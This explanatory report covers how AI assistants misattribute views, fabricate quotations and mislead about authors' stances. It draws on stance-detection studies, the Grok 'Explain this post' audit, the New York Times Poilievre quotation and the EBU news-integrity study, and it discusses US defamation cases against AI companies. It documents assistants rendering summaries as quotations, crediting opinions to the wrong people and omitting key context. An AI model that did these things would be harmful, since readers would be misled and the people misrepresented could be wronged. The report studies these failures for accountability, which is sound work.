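The company that runs a service can also slant its output. The social network X has an "Explain this post" button, which uses the model Grok to add context to a post. X publishes the instructions behind the button, so the researchers could run them on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok returned three claims per post in each of five runs, for a total of 1,170. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged which side each claim supported.

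For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, a majority supported the post and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated that a claim was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% interval, 9 to 38 points).

The researchers then removed the instructions' four guidelines one at a time. The gap depended mainly on the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives. Including it widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it the remaining gap was not statistically significant. Another guideline, to provide only context and backstory, raised the share of neutral claims.

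The audit covers one topic and uses posts from 2016. It measures the stance of the context that Grok added, not of any description of the person who wrote the post. But a user may confuse the two. If an assistant with a similar instruction explains the economist's essays and adds new arguments against the council's scheme, the user could easily attribute those arguments to the economist.

### Moving from the passage to the person

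More of the author's writing ought to help with the second step. In an experiment described earlier, summaries of users' past posts made models much better at identifying their political side. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) got less consistent results on stance itself in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the stance labels from the 2016 tweets, and added each author's earlier tweets when available.

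Adding the earlier tweets to the prompt raised the F-score from 68.4 to 70.4. After further training on the task, the model scored 71.4 without the earlier tweets and 69.1 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a weak test of whether an author's history helps, because the typical author had only one tweet in the collection. In a collection of business reviews, where the typical author had written six, history raised the trained model's score at predicting star ratings from 70.9 to 74.4.

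One tweet attacked a politician named Harper for leaving family planning out of foreign aid, and the model had to name the author's stance on atheism. When it saw only the tweet, it answered "against". When it also saw the author's history, which included complaints about religious groups getting into public schools, it answered "in favour", which matched the human label.

This counts as a success, but the reasoning is weak. Many religious people also want religious groups kept out of public schools, so the history makes atheism more likely but doesn't prove it. An assistant that told a user "this person is an atheist" on that basis would present a guess as the author's view, even though the guess happened to match the label.

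For another tweet, adding the author's earlier tweets led the model to the wrong answer. The tweet accused pro-choice people who circumcise their babies of hypocrisy, and its label was "against" legal abortion. The model answered correctly from the tweet alone, but changed its answer to "in favour" when given the earlier tweets, which also covered child support, feminism and violence against women. Soni and colleagues suggest that it generalised from the author's broader ideology and overlooked what this tweet said about abortion, though this is an untested interpretation of one example.

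A restaurant review is closer to the economist's case. The customer praised the Chinese food and gave four stars, but the model that had seen the customer's earlier reviews, mostly long complaints, predicted one star. If the user pasted three critical essays followed by a supportive one, a model might discount the fourth essay's praise in the same way.

Asking the model the same question several times is not a reliable check, because its answers can agree and still be wrong. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, built 2,499 prediction tasks from the comments of 500 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. In each task, the model gets a user's comments from earlier discussions, typically about 15 of them, and has to predict which of several positions the user will take in a new one. When Gemini 3.7 Flash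 answered four times, it gave only 1.29 different positions on average, and about two times in three the user's actual position was not among them.

When another method asked the model for more varied answers, they included the user's actual position 73.2% of the time. The model picked that position in only 34.8% of those cases, not much better than choosing at random from four. Predicting what someone will say in a new discussion is harder than working out what they have already said, so an assistant should do better on the economist. Even so, if it gives the same answer about the economist four times, it may be making the same mistake each time.

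Zhao and colleagues had more success, though not much more, when they made the model judge the user's comments one at a time. For each comment, the model estimates how relevant it is to the question and how probable each position is in light of it. The method then gives each position a score:

score for a position = sum over comments of (share of relevance × log of the position's probability)

The shares of relevance add up to 1. Suppose the question is whether the economist wants to keep the charge or scrap it. Two complaints about the price each get a share of 0.2 and fit both positions equally well, so they add the same amount to both scores and don't affect which score is higher. The request about extending the zone gets a share of 0.6 and makes "keep" 90% probable and "scrap" 10%. The score for "keep" is therefore higher by 0.6 × log 9, which favours it by a factor of about 3.7.

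The method combines this score with the model's direct estimate. On 781 test cases with the small model Qwen3-8B, it raised the F-score from 19.27 to 21.83, which is still low. The formula has no term for how the comments were chosen, so hand-picked essays would still produce misleading estimates.

Models can also guess an author's politics from writing about other things. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B whether 3,511 Debate.org users and 1,992 Reddit users were Republicans or Democrats. The Debate.org users had stated their party, and the researchers labelled the Reddit users by their activity in partisan communities.

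Single texts were weak evidence. GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Combining many texts by one person worked better. On nonpolitical Reddit posts, the score rose from 0.606 for single texts to 0.799 when the researchers combined only the texts the model was most confident about. Words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" appeared in texts that it classified with high confidence.

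This study concerns party allegiance, not stance on a policy, and its users were unusually open about their politics. An assistant should avoid the shortcut it suggests, which is to guess the economist's party from the vocabulary of three essays and then assume the party's usual position on road charges. Counting only the most confident readings could also mislead the assistant, because the economist's angriest essays about the price might produce those readings, and calmer essays that support the charge would be discarded.

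None of these results shows how a model's answer changes with the mix of supportive and critical passages by one author. Soni and colleagues compared answers with and without an author's history, and Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing one user's history with another's. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026) describes an audit that comes closer in that it rewrites a single message and checks whether the model's estimate of the user's stance changes. However, the audit leaves out the user's last message and rewrites the last message from the other person in the conversation, so it doesn't vary what the user wrote.

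A researcher could test the economist's case by giving a model three critical essays, then three supportive ones, then various mixtures, and asking the same question each time. The economist's overall stance would be the same throughout, so any change in the answer, other than in its confidence, would measure how far the selection of essays can mislead the model.

### When background on the subject interferes

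An assistant with web access may look up the congestion charge before it interprets the essays. This seems sensible, since a reader who doesn't know the price or the exemptions may misunderstand complaints about them. In *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, Nguyen and Kim (2025) tested the idea on tweets about 12 targets, including Donald Trump, face masks and abortion. Eight models classified the tweets with and without information about the target from Wikipedia or a web search.

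Accuracy fell in most cases when the models received extra information. The smallest Llama model lost about 12 percentage points on two of the three tweet collections when given Wikipedia text, while the largest Qwen model lost between 0.8 and 3.2 points. The extra information helped in a few cases. An older kind of language model that the researchers had trained for the task usually gained slightly from the same material, so the information was of some use.

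Performance seems to have fallen because the models mixed up the stance of the background with the stance of the tweet. Nguyen and Kim had each model judge the background text separately, then checked whether its answers about the tweets moved towards that judgement. The answers did move that way in 11 of 12 combinations of model and collection, and the moves produced more wrong answers than right ones. When the researchers told the models to use the information without adopting its stance, and to reason step by step, performance still fell in most cases.

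These findings concern stance directly, but the added text was about the target, not the author. The models are also old, and the smaller loss for the biggest one suggests that better models may resist the effect. Still, if the first search result is a motoring group's attack on the charge, the assistant may read the economist's essays as more hostile than they are. It could guard against this by noting what each essay asks the council to do before looking up the scheme.

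### When the excerpt conflicts with model memory

What a model learned in training can contradict the essays more directly. Suppose the economist is well known, and the model learned that they are one of the charge's main supporters. The user then pastes three of the economist's essays attacking it. Which source the model should trust more depends on how the essays were chosen and when the economist wrote them.

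The calculation from the previous section shows how much the conclusion depends on how the model assumes the essays were selected. Suppose the model's memory makes the odds 9 to 1 that the economist is a supporter. If there is an even chance that someone picked the essays for their criticism, the essays favour "opponent" by only 1.5 to 1. The odds are then 6 to 1 that the economist is a supporter, a probability of 86%. If the model treats the essays as a random sample, they favour "opponent" by 64 to 1, and the probability that the economist is an opponent is 88%.

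The experiments above offer only indirect evidence of what models do here. Nguyen and Kim found that models' answers shifted towards text in the prompt even when the instructions warned against this, which suggests that pasted essays could easily override what a model remembers about the economist. But their models were choosing between two pieces of text, one of which contained the right answer. In the rewriting experiment, what the models learned in training seems to have influenced their edits of the text they were given, but this was a general leaning on a topic rather than knowledge about a person.

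Another part of the summary study tests more directly how models weigh a written claim against memory. Alessa and colleagues gave models real news items from after their training, along with negated versions of real items, and asked whether each was true. In the earlier version of the study, Llama 3 8B judged 75% of the real items and 58% of the negated ones true, while Phi-3-mini judged only 9% and 2% true.

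Reminding Llama 3 8B of its knowledge cutoff did not help it tell real news from false. It accepted fewer items of both kinds, 50% of the real ones and 37% of the false ones, and it judged both versions of a story correctly slightly less often. The models tested were small, and they judged facts, not opinions. They did nearly as badly on news from before their training ended, so missing knowledge of recent events explains only a little of the failure. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model always follows its prompt or always follows what it learned in training.

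A model that relies on its training data would wrongly report that an economist supports the charge if the economist turned against it last month, after the training ended. A model that relies on the prompt would wrongly report that a lifelong supporter opposes the charge if critics had pasted in three of the supporter's old complaints. The dates of the essays would help to distinguish the two cases, as would a search for anything the economist has written since.

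Often the conflict is only apparent, because the memory is about the charge and the essays are about its price.

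## Ways of crediting people with views they do not hold

If an assistant reads three critical essays and tells the user that the economist opposes the charge, it commits a *misattribution*, which means crediting a person with words or views that are not theirs. This kind of misattribution is hard to spot because the assistant can make it without misquoting anything. Others are easier to detect because the words are missing from the source or someone else said them.

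The usual safeguard is a quotation check, in which someone looks for the quoted words in the cited source and confirms who said them. The table shows how this check would handle seven mistakes about the economist.

| Mistake | Example | Does a quotation check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | The assistant credits the economist with a remark the mayor made at the same debate | Yes |
| Invented words | It quotes a sentence that nobody wrote | Yes |
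| Altered words | The essay calls the price "hard to defend", and the assistant quotes "indefensible" | Yes |
| Summary printed as a quotation | It puts its own summary of the essays in quotation marks | Yes |
| Reported or satirical view | It quotes the shopkeepers' objections, which the economist set out in order to answer them, as the economist's opinion | Rarely |
| Old view given as current | It quotes doubts from before the charge began as the economist's present position | Only if the checker looks at the date |
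| Part given as the whole | It quotes three complaints accurately and concludes that the economist opposes the charge | No |

The check also has nothing to work on when an assistant paraphrases, because there are no quoted words to look up.

### A summary printed as a quotation

On 14 April 2026, The New York Times published an article about by-elections that had given Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, a majority government. Some opposition Conservatives had switched to Carney's Liberals, and the article quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as attacking them in a speech in March. The quotation said that "if these turncoats have any shred of integrity left", they should resign that night and run in a by-election the next day. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that the quotation also appeared in print,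 on page A7.

Poilievre never said the words that *The New York Times* quoted. Cyca recounts in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (2026) that a reader named Iris looked for them in his March speeches, did not find them, and asked the reporter on Bluesky the day after publication where they came from. The newspaper corrected the article on 1 May. In an editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, it explained that the remark was an "A.I.-generated summary of his views about Canadian politics" that the AI had "rendered as a quotation", and that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. The article now quotes a speech from April, in which, according to the note, Poilievre did not call the defectors turncoats.

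A spokesperson for the paper told Cyca's magazine, The Walrus, that the reporter had used AI to find Poilievre's most recent public remarks. The tool supplied links to a video of a speech and what appeared to be quotations transcribed from it, including the false remark. The spokesperson would not name the tool, and blamed the slow correction on the reporter not using Bluesky regularly.

The false remark was believable because Poilievre really was angry. CP24 (2026) reported a statement about the by-elections in which he blamed "backroom deals with politicians who betrayed the people who voted for them". A reader who knew his views would have had little reason to doubt that he had also called those politicians turncoats.

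In the April speech, Poilievre gave his personal opinion that when a member switches parties, "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out". That would give voters a new power, whereas the false remark has him calling on the defectors to resign at once. He may favour both, but the passage supports only the petition. So even without quotation marks, the original sentence would not have been an accurate account of the passage.

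### Twenty-six quotations in one book

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effects on truth, came out in May 2026. Within a week, journalists had found more than half a dozen fake or wrongly credited quotations in the sections they reviewed, according to The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. Rosenbaum had disclosed in his acknowledgements that he used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) later reported that 26 quotations did not hold up.

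An earlier edition of Rosenbaum's book quoted the technology journalist Kara Swisher as comparing an advanced language model to a mirror that "reflects our own morality back at us". Swisher told The New York Times that she "never said that". Rosenbaum says the new edition quotes her correctly and that he confirmed the words with her.

A book credited the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett with a view she rejects. It quoted her as writing that emotions "aren't just reactions to truth", which implies that they are at least partly reactions. Barrett replied that the words were not in her book and that emotions are not reactions.

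The book joined a real phrase by Lee McIntyre, a philosopher who writes about attacks on truth, to one he did not recall using, in which falsehood serves "to displace truth as a societal value". McIntyre saw a problem only with the wording. He said that the ideas agreed with his work and that someone could describe it this way without the quotation marks.

The words the book credited to Meredith Broussard, who writes about the limits of AI, were hers, but she said them in a 2023 radio interview, not in the book that Rosenbaum cited. When a quotation fails a check against the cited source, that shows that something is wrong with the citation, but not that the person never said the words. Similarly, if a user asks about a sentence that isn't in the three pasted essays, an assistant can say so, but the economist may have written it in one of the other 47.

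The errors survived five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum says the editors caught obvious errors, such as dead links and false reference numbers, but missed some that read smoothly. He also says the AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. He has an interest in that account, but it is plausible. In the experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues, models changed the strength of people's opinions despite instructions to preserve their meaning, and a model polishing a paragraph might well reword the quotations in it too.

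### How often assistants misquote

Two well-publicised cases are weak evidence of how common the problem is. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is a better guide. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches and included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

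Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context. They also assessed whether each answer separated opinion from fact and whether it added opinions that readers might credit to the broadcaster. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the errors, defines a problem as "significant" if it could materially mislead the user. The journalists checked direct quotations by comparing the words with the cited source and confirming who said them.

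Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often. These figures imply a rate of about 10% for ChatGPT and Perplexity combined.

Some quotations had no visible source. Gemini wrote that Orbán "is described as" Putin's bridgehead in the EU, but the journalists could not find that phrase in the article it cited. Other quotations were attributed to the wrong person. ChatGPT credited Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the cited article made clear that his economy minister had said it.

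ChatGPT also quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said "It's a very stupid thing to do", and several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, quoting only that word. The journalist who checked the answer thought the mistake probably came from these reports. If so, ChatGPT presented the reporters' summary as a quotation, as the tool in the Poilievre case did with a summary it had written itself.

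The journalists were judging how assistants treated their own employers' work while the EBU was pressing regulators to act, so outside judges might have been more lenient. The rate of significant problems with quotations also varied from 2% at one broadcaster to 25% at another. The EBU suggests that some of the variation between broadcasters may be because journalists interpreted the rating scale differently.

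The models, including GPT-4o in ChatGPT and 2.5 Flash in Gemini, are also old by now. In the BBC's own results, 37% of answers had significant problems of any kind, down from 51% in a smaller study from December 2024. In a press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 results in July 2026. The 12% therefore describes free assistants in mid-2025 and may be too high for current ones, although the Poilievre case shows that the fault had not disappeared by April 2026.

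### Naming the wrong author, or none

Sometimes the user pastes a passage without the author's name and asks who wrote it. If the assistant names the wrong person, anything it then says about the author's overall stance will be about that person instead of the actual author.

In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 11 models attribute quotations to their authors. Their benchmark, AttriBench, has two collections. One contains 7,964 quotations, with equal numbers from Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The other has 7,656, divided equally among Asian, Black, Latino and white authors. Models recognise famous authors more often, so the researchers matched the groups for fame, using the number of Google results for each author's name.

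When the researchers asked directly for the author, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among the strongest models tested, were right about 25 to 27% of the time on the first collection and 21 to 23% on the second. At least six other models were right less than 10% of the time on both. Some of the remaining answers gave no name rather than a wrong one.

In the first collection, the two leading models were about 10 percentage points more accurate for white men than for any other group. In the second, nine of the 11 models identified white authors at least twice as often as Latino or Asian authors. Matching for fame makes it unlikely that these gaps arise only because the white authors were better known, though search result counts are a rough measure of fame.

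The researchers also asked the models to summarise the context in which each quotation was written, without asking for a name. GPT-5.1 named nobody for 47% of the quotations by white men and 64% of those by Black women. Leaving out a name may be sensible if the model can't identify the author, so the researchers repeated the request with the author's name in the prompt. GPT-5.1 failed to give the right name for only about 4% of quotations in each of the four groups. Llama 4 Maverick still failed for 15% of quotations by white men and 26% of those by Black women.

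The models had to answer from memory, without web search, and the researchers had turned off step-by-step reasoning or, for one model, set it to the minimum. An assistant with web access should do better. Still, an assistant that can't search has good reason not to guess which economist wrote an unsigned paragraph about congestion charges, especially if that economist is not famous.

Leaving out a name also matters when the author is known. If the assistant writes "the charge costs night-shift workers more than they gain" without naming the economist, it presents an opinion as fact, and the user can't weigh it against the economist's other work.

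### Real words, someone else's opinion

The EBU study found the same problem in answers about the news. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. This was the opinion of a politician, Alexandr Vondra, in an interview that Copilot used as its source. The journalists found significant problems with separating opinion from fact, or with crediting opinions to the right people, in 6% of all answers.

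Assistants also made the opposite mistake of crediting an opinion to whoever had reported it. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics, although SVT had only reported what critics said. In another answer, it credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with the view that the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia, when VRT was quoting a financial economist.

Perplexity attributed a position to a Georgian broadcaster that had not taken one. It found nothing in the broadcaster's reporting about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". Skinner found a similar error in scholars who credited Marsilius of Padua with a doctrine on a subject he had not addressed.

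Satire makes it harder still to tell whose view the words express. When Radio France asked the same question about Musk, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts" as evidence that Musk had given the salute. The link led to a video by The Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of this. Gemini had also changed "it wasn't" to "it is not" in one of the French quotations. A quotation check would flag this minor change of tense but could easily miss that the speaker was joking.

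The citation was often the clearest warning sign in these answers. Across all assistants, 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems, such as links that did not support the claim or no links at all. Gemini's rate was 72%, and no other assistant's was above 24%. In 54% of its answers, Gemini used phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" but gave no direct link or linked to someone else's page. The EBU suggests that the request to use a particular broadcaster may have prompted this, and that Gemini followed the instruction in its wording but not in its choice of sources.

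That matters for questions about individuals, which also name the source in advance. Asking what the economist thinks of the exemptions invites an answer that starts "According to the economist", even if the assistant has found nothing the economist wrote about them. A link to the essay would at least let the user check the attribution.

A paraphrase can change an opinion even when it draws on the right source and names the right person. When the Spanish broadcaster RTVE asked ChatGPT what the French politician Marine Le Pen had done, the answer discussed Jordan Bardella, her successor as party leader, as a possible presidential candidate and said that he lacked "experience". The source had suggested that he lacked "preparation", which RTVE called "a very relevant nuance". Experience is mostly a matter of what he has done so far, while preparation is a judgement about whether he is ready,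 so someone could believe he lacks one without believing he lacks the other.

Changes like this are hard to find because nothing marks the words as a quotation. The US broadcaster NPR reported that in one answer, Perplexity didn't use quotation marks to separate copied words from paraphrased ones, so readers couldn't tell which words to check.

### Old views and missing parts

When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford". Its source was a BBC article from 2006. Copilot also told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope, in an answer that gave the date of his death. Both errors concerned facts, but an assistant could misreport someone's views in the same way. If the economist wrote "I cannot support this charge" a year before it began and has since changed sides, an assistant that reported this opposition in the present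 tense would misstate the economist's position, even if it quoted the sentence exactly and linked to the right essay.

It is harder to keep track of people's opinions than of who is pope, because most people do not announce a change of mind. The economist may have become a supporter gradually over several essays without ever writing that the earlier essay was wrong, so a search for a sentence from it would find no correction.

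An answer can also mislead by leaving things out. When Czech Radio asked what China exports, Copilot cited an article about a radio debate between two people with opposing views but mentioned only one of the views. Overall, 14% of answers had significant problems with missing context. The rate was 23% for Copilot, which had the best record on quotations, and around 10% for the other three assistants. SVT thought Copilot's answers were too short to explain complex issues properly.

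ChatGPT misrepresented one group of researchers' findings by leaving out a single number. It told VRT that of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. The researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. ChatGPT's version makes the effect look rare, at 11% of events, when the researchers had found it in 86% of the events they studied.

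An assistant omits the same kind of number if it tells the user that "the economist consistently criticises the charge" without saying that it has read only three essays.

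## When a false account of someone's views is defamation

Suppose the economist learns that an assistant has been telling people she opposes the congestion charge, and she wants to know whether she can sue. In the United States, she would have to show that the answer made a factual claim, that the claim was false in substance, that it reached someone else, that it damaged her reputation, and that the company behind the assistant was at fault. States word these requirements differently. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) gives five elements for Delaware and a shorter list for Tennessee, which focuses on what the speaker knew or should have checked. The First Amendment limits such suits in every state.

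She would probably lose a defamation claim, because opposing a congestion charge is respectable and the false answer hardly harms her reputation. The other requirements still matter, because assistants can also attribute disreputable views to people.

### Whether a stance is a fact

The leading case on fact and opinion is Milkovich v. Lorain Journal (1990). An Ohio newspaper columnist had written that everyone at a wrestling match knew that the coach, Michael Milkovich, later lied under oath about a brawl there. The newspaper defended the column as opinion. The US Supreme Court refused to create a separate exemption for opinion and asked instead whether a reasonable reader could take the words to state or imply something that evidence could prove false. Evidence can prove an accusation of lying under oath false, even if the writer adds "in my opinion".

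The Court's example of an opinion protected from defamation suits is a statement that a mayor shows abysmal ignorance by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin. The example seems to assume that the mayor does accept them. If the mayor had never expressed any such views, the statement would look much more like one that evidence could disprove.

"She opposes the charge" can also be proved true or false. A sentence in the economist's published work such as "on balance I would keep the charge" would show that the assistant was wrong. "She is no friend of the motorist" is too vague to prove either way. An assistant can make its answer read as interpretation by showing its reasoning, for example by writing that she attacks the price in all three essays and may therefore oppose the whole scheme. Under Milkovich, however, a conclusion can still imply a falsehood if the facts offered in support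 are wrong or incomplete. An assistant that has seen only three of 50 essays would be safer if it also said so.

A divided record would also make the economist's case harder to win. People who sue over speech on public matters generally have to prove that it was false, and an author will struggle to prove that one reading of her position is false if readers can reasonably disagree about it. Skinner's doubts about whether authors hold a single position would help the defendant in court.

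### How wrong a quotation has to be

Under defamation law, a statement with small errors still counts as true if its substance is true. The Supreme Court applied this rule to quotations in Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, sued over a profile in which the journalist Janet Malcolm quoted him as saying that senior colleagues saw him as an "intellectual gigolo". The phrase was not on her interview tapes. The Court held that even a deliberate change to someone's words does not make a quotation legally false unless it materially changes the meaning.

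Five of the six disputed passages differed enough from the tapes for a jury to consider them. In the sixth, Malcolm quoted Masson as saying he changed his middle name because "it sounded better", when he had said he "just liked it". The Court thought this difference immaterial. A jury found for Malcolm in 1994.

A false quotation can hurt someone by attributing an untrue factual claim to them, such as a confession to a crime they didn't commit. The Court also recognised that it can hurt them by making them look arrogant or hateful simply for having said it. A false account of someone's stance usually hurts them in this second way, by suggesting something bad about their character.

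The Court gave writers some freedom to interpret an ambiguous source when they paraphrase it, but less when they quote it, because readers take words in quotation marks to be the speaker's own. So an assistant takes a greater legal risk when it presents its summary as a quotation, as the tool in the Poilievre case did. In the invented remark, Poilievre demanded immediate resignations, when he had actually proposed a petition. A court might well call that change material, but it is much harder to see how it would damage the reputation of a politician who had already accused the same people of betrayal.

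### True words that give a false picture

Courts have also held speakers responsible for what they leave out. In Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols (1978), a newspaper reported that a woman had shot Mrs Nichols after finding her own husband at Mrs Nichols's home. Readers could easily infer an affair, but the newspaper had left out that Mr Nichols and some neighbours were there too. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that the truth of each sentence was no defence if the article as a whole conveyed something false.

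A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to an excerpt in Price v. Stossel (2010). ABC had broadcast part of a sermon in which the preacher Frederick Price seemed to boast of his mansion, yacht and private jet. In the full sermon, he was speaking as an imaginary rich man who was unhappy. A lower court had dismissed his suit because Price really was wealthy. The appeals court disagreed, and compared the meaning of the clip with that of the same words in the full sermon. Under this approach, a speaker's exact words can amount to a misquotation if editing changes their meaning.

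Shirley Sherrod's case looks similar, since the clip of her speech left out the point of the story she was telling. She sued Breitbart in 2011, but the parties settled in 2015, so no court decided whether the clip defamed her.

These cases don't oblige anyone to include every favourable fact. Several courts also require evidence that the speaker intended or endorsed the false implication, which is hard to apply to a language model. An assistant that quotes only three of the economist's complaints may give readers a false impression of her stance. She could use the other 47 essays to show that the impression was false, but she would still have to show that it disgraced her.

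### Who heard it, and what they thought

A statement usually counts as published if it reaches one person other than its subject, so an assistant's answer to a single user can qualify, but not an answer the economist gets by asking about herself. She also needs some evidence of what the assistant told other people, and she has very little when those chats are private.

To count as defamatory, a statement must tend to make others think less of the person. "She opposes the charge" could do that in unusual circumstances, for example if the economist runs a charity that raises money to defend the charge, since the sentence might then suggest that she is deceiving her donors. A false report that she had praised racial segregation would be damaging in almost any circumstances. Courts often treat the bare label "racist" as opinion, but whether she wrote a particular sentence is a matter of fact.

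Misreporting an author's stance can defame someone else. If an assistant wrongly says that an economist accused the head of the transport department of taking bribes, the official has a stronger defamation claim than the economist does.

*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes Sergii Grybniak's lawsuits against Google and X. He alleges that both companies' AI tools told users a federal court had held him responsible for deception. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused him of fraud in a sale of crypto tokens. The court found that he had failed to register the sale but left the fraud allegations undecided, and he settled without admitting them. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who runs the blog, thinks one sample answer was right about the SEC but apparently wrong about the court.

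Of the US suits, Grybniak's come closest to being about a misreported stance. He complains that the assistants overstated real documents and attributed to a court an accusation that only the regulator had made, not that they invented his legal troubles. The Volokh Conspiracy counted his suits as the eighth and ninth such claims in US courts, and noted that newspapers often face suits of this type.

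### Actual malice when the speaker is a model

In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the Supreme Court defined *actual malice* as knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. It doesn't require spite. Recklessness means more than carelessness, and a later ruling required evidence that the speaker had serious doubts about the truth and published anyway. A *public figure* has to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases.

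An economist with 50 essays on one policy might well count as a public figure on that subject. In Walters v. OpenAI, the court treated a radio host as one because he had chosen to join the debate on gun rights and had an audience he could reply to, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Someone who is not a public figure generally has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

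If a newspaper had published the false account, the economist could ask what the reporter knew. But nobody at an AI company reads each answer before it goes out, so usually no employee has any belief about her. A model may have processed evidence that contradicts its answer, but the legal test concerns a person's state of mind. Adams explains that a plaintiff suing an organisation must eventually show that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with actual malice.

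The possibility that the excerpts were hand-picked makes this odder. In the earlier example, an assistant that gave that possibility an even chance would put the probability that she is an opponent at 60%. A reporter who was that unsure and still wrote "she opposes the charge" would have shown something like recklessness. When an assistant writes the same sentence, the doubt exists at most as a number inside the model, and no employee has looked at that number.

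A user who picked the three essays to make the economist look like an opponent knows the picture is false, but the company produced the sentence. If the user then posts the answer online, the economist has a more conventional case on fault, though against the user rather than the company.

Notifying the company is the most promising way to establish actual malice. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) suggests that it might be enough if the company's executives and lawyers learn that particular statements are false and its AI keeps making them. The company would then be roughly like a publisher that keeps selling a book after learning that a page of it is false. A general complaint that chatbots make mistakes would not be enough, because it would not identify any false statement about the economist.

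### What the courts have decided so far

The first US case to produce a full ruling began when a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of defrauding and embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that Walters was not a party to that lawsuit and that nobody had accused him of any such thing.

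The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact, and that Riehl had not believed it. Gibson Dunn, the firm that represented OpenAI, attributes the ruling to the company's warnings about errors and to "red flags" in the conversation, such as ChatGPT telling Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it.

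Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that the model produced false statements. According to Loeb & Loeb, the court said this would amount to strict liability, in which a company pays for every error however careful it has been. The court found no evidence of actual malice either. It did not decide what would happen if the recipient believed the answer, or if the company had received a warning about that specific falsehood.

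Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is trying to prove that Google had such a warning. In his complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), he alleges that Google's AI tools spread "radioactive lies" about him for nearly two years. He says that in December 2023 he found Google's Bard chatbot falsely tying him to a white supremacist and alerted the company on X. An employee corresponded with him about the problem, then told him she had been unable to help and had resigned. He wrote to Google again in July and August 2025, and its legal department received both letters.

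Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) suggests that Google could be liable for linking Starbuck to a white supremacist, but the court's opinion treats that link as background. Starbuck is suing over 22 later statements from August to October 2025, none of which describes his opinions. They include claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record, and that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google has not argued that any of the statements is true.

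On 24 July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. At that stage, a Delaware judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide only whether he could win, not whether he is likely to. Google objected that Starbuck had not named the people who received the statements. Adams pointed to two people who Starbuck said had approached him after a Google tool gave them statements about assault allegations or the Capitol riot. She also accepted for now an unusual piece of evidence, a report allegedly generated by Google's own AI that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users.

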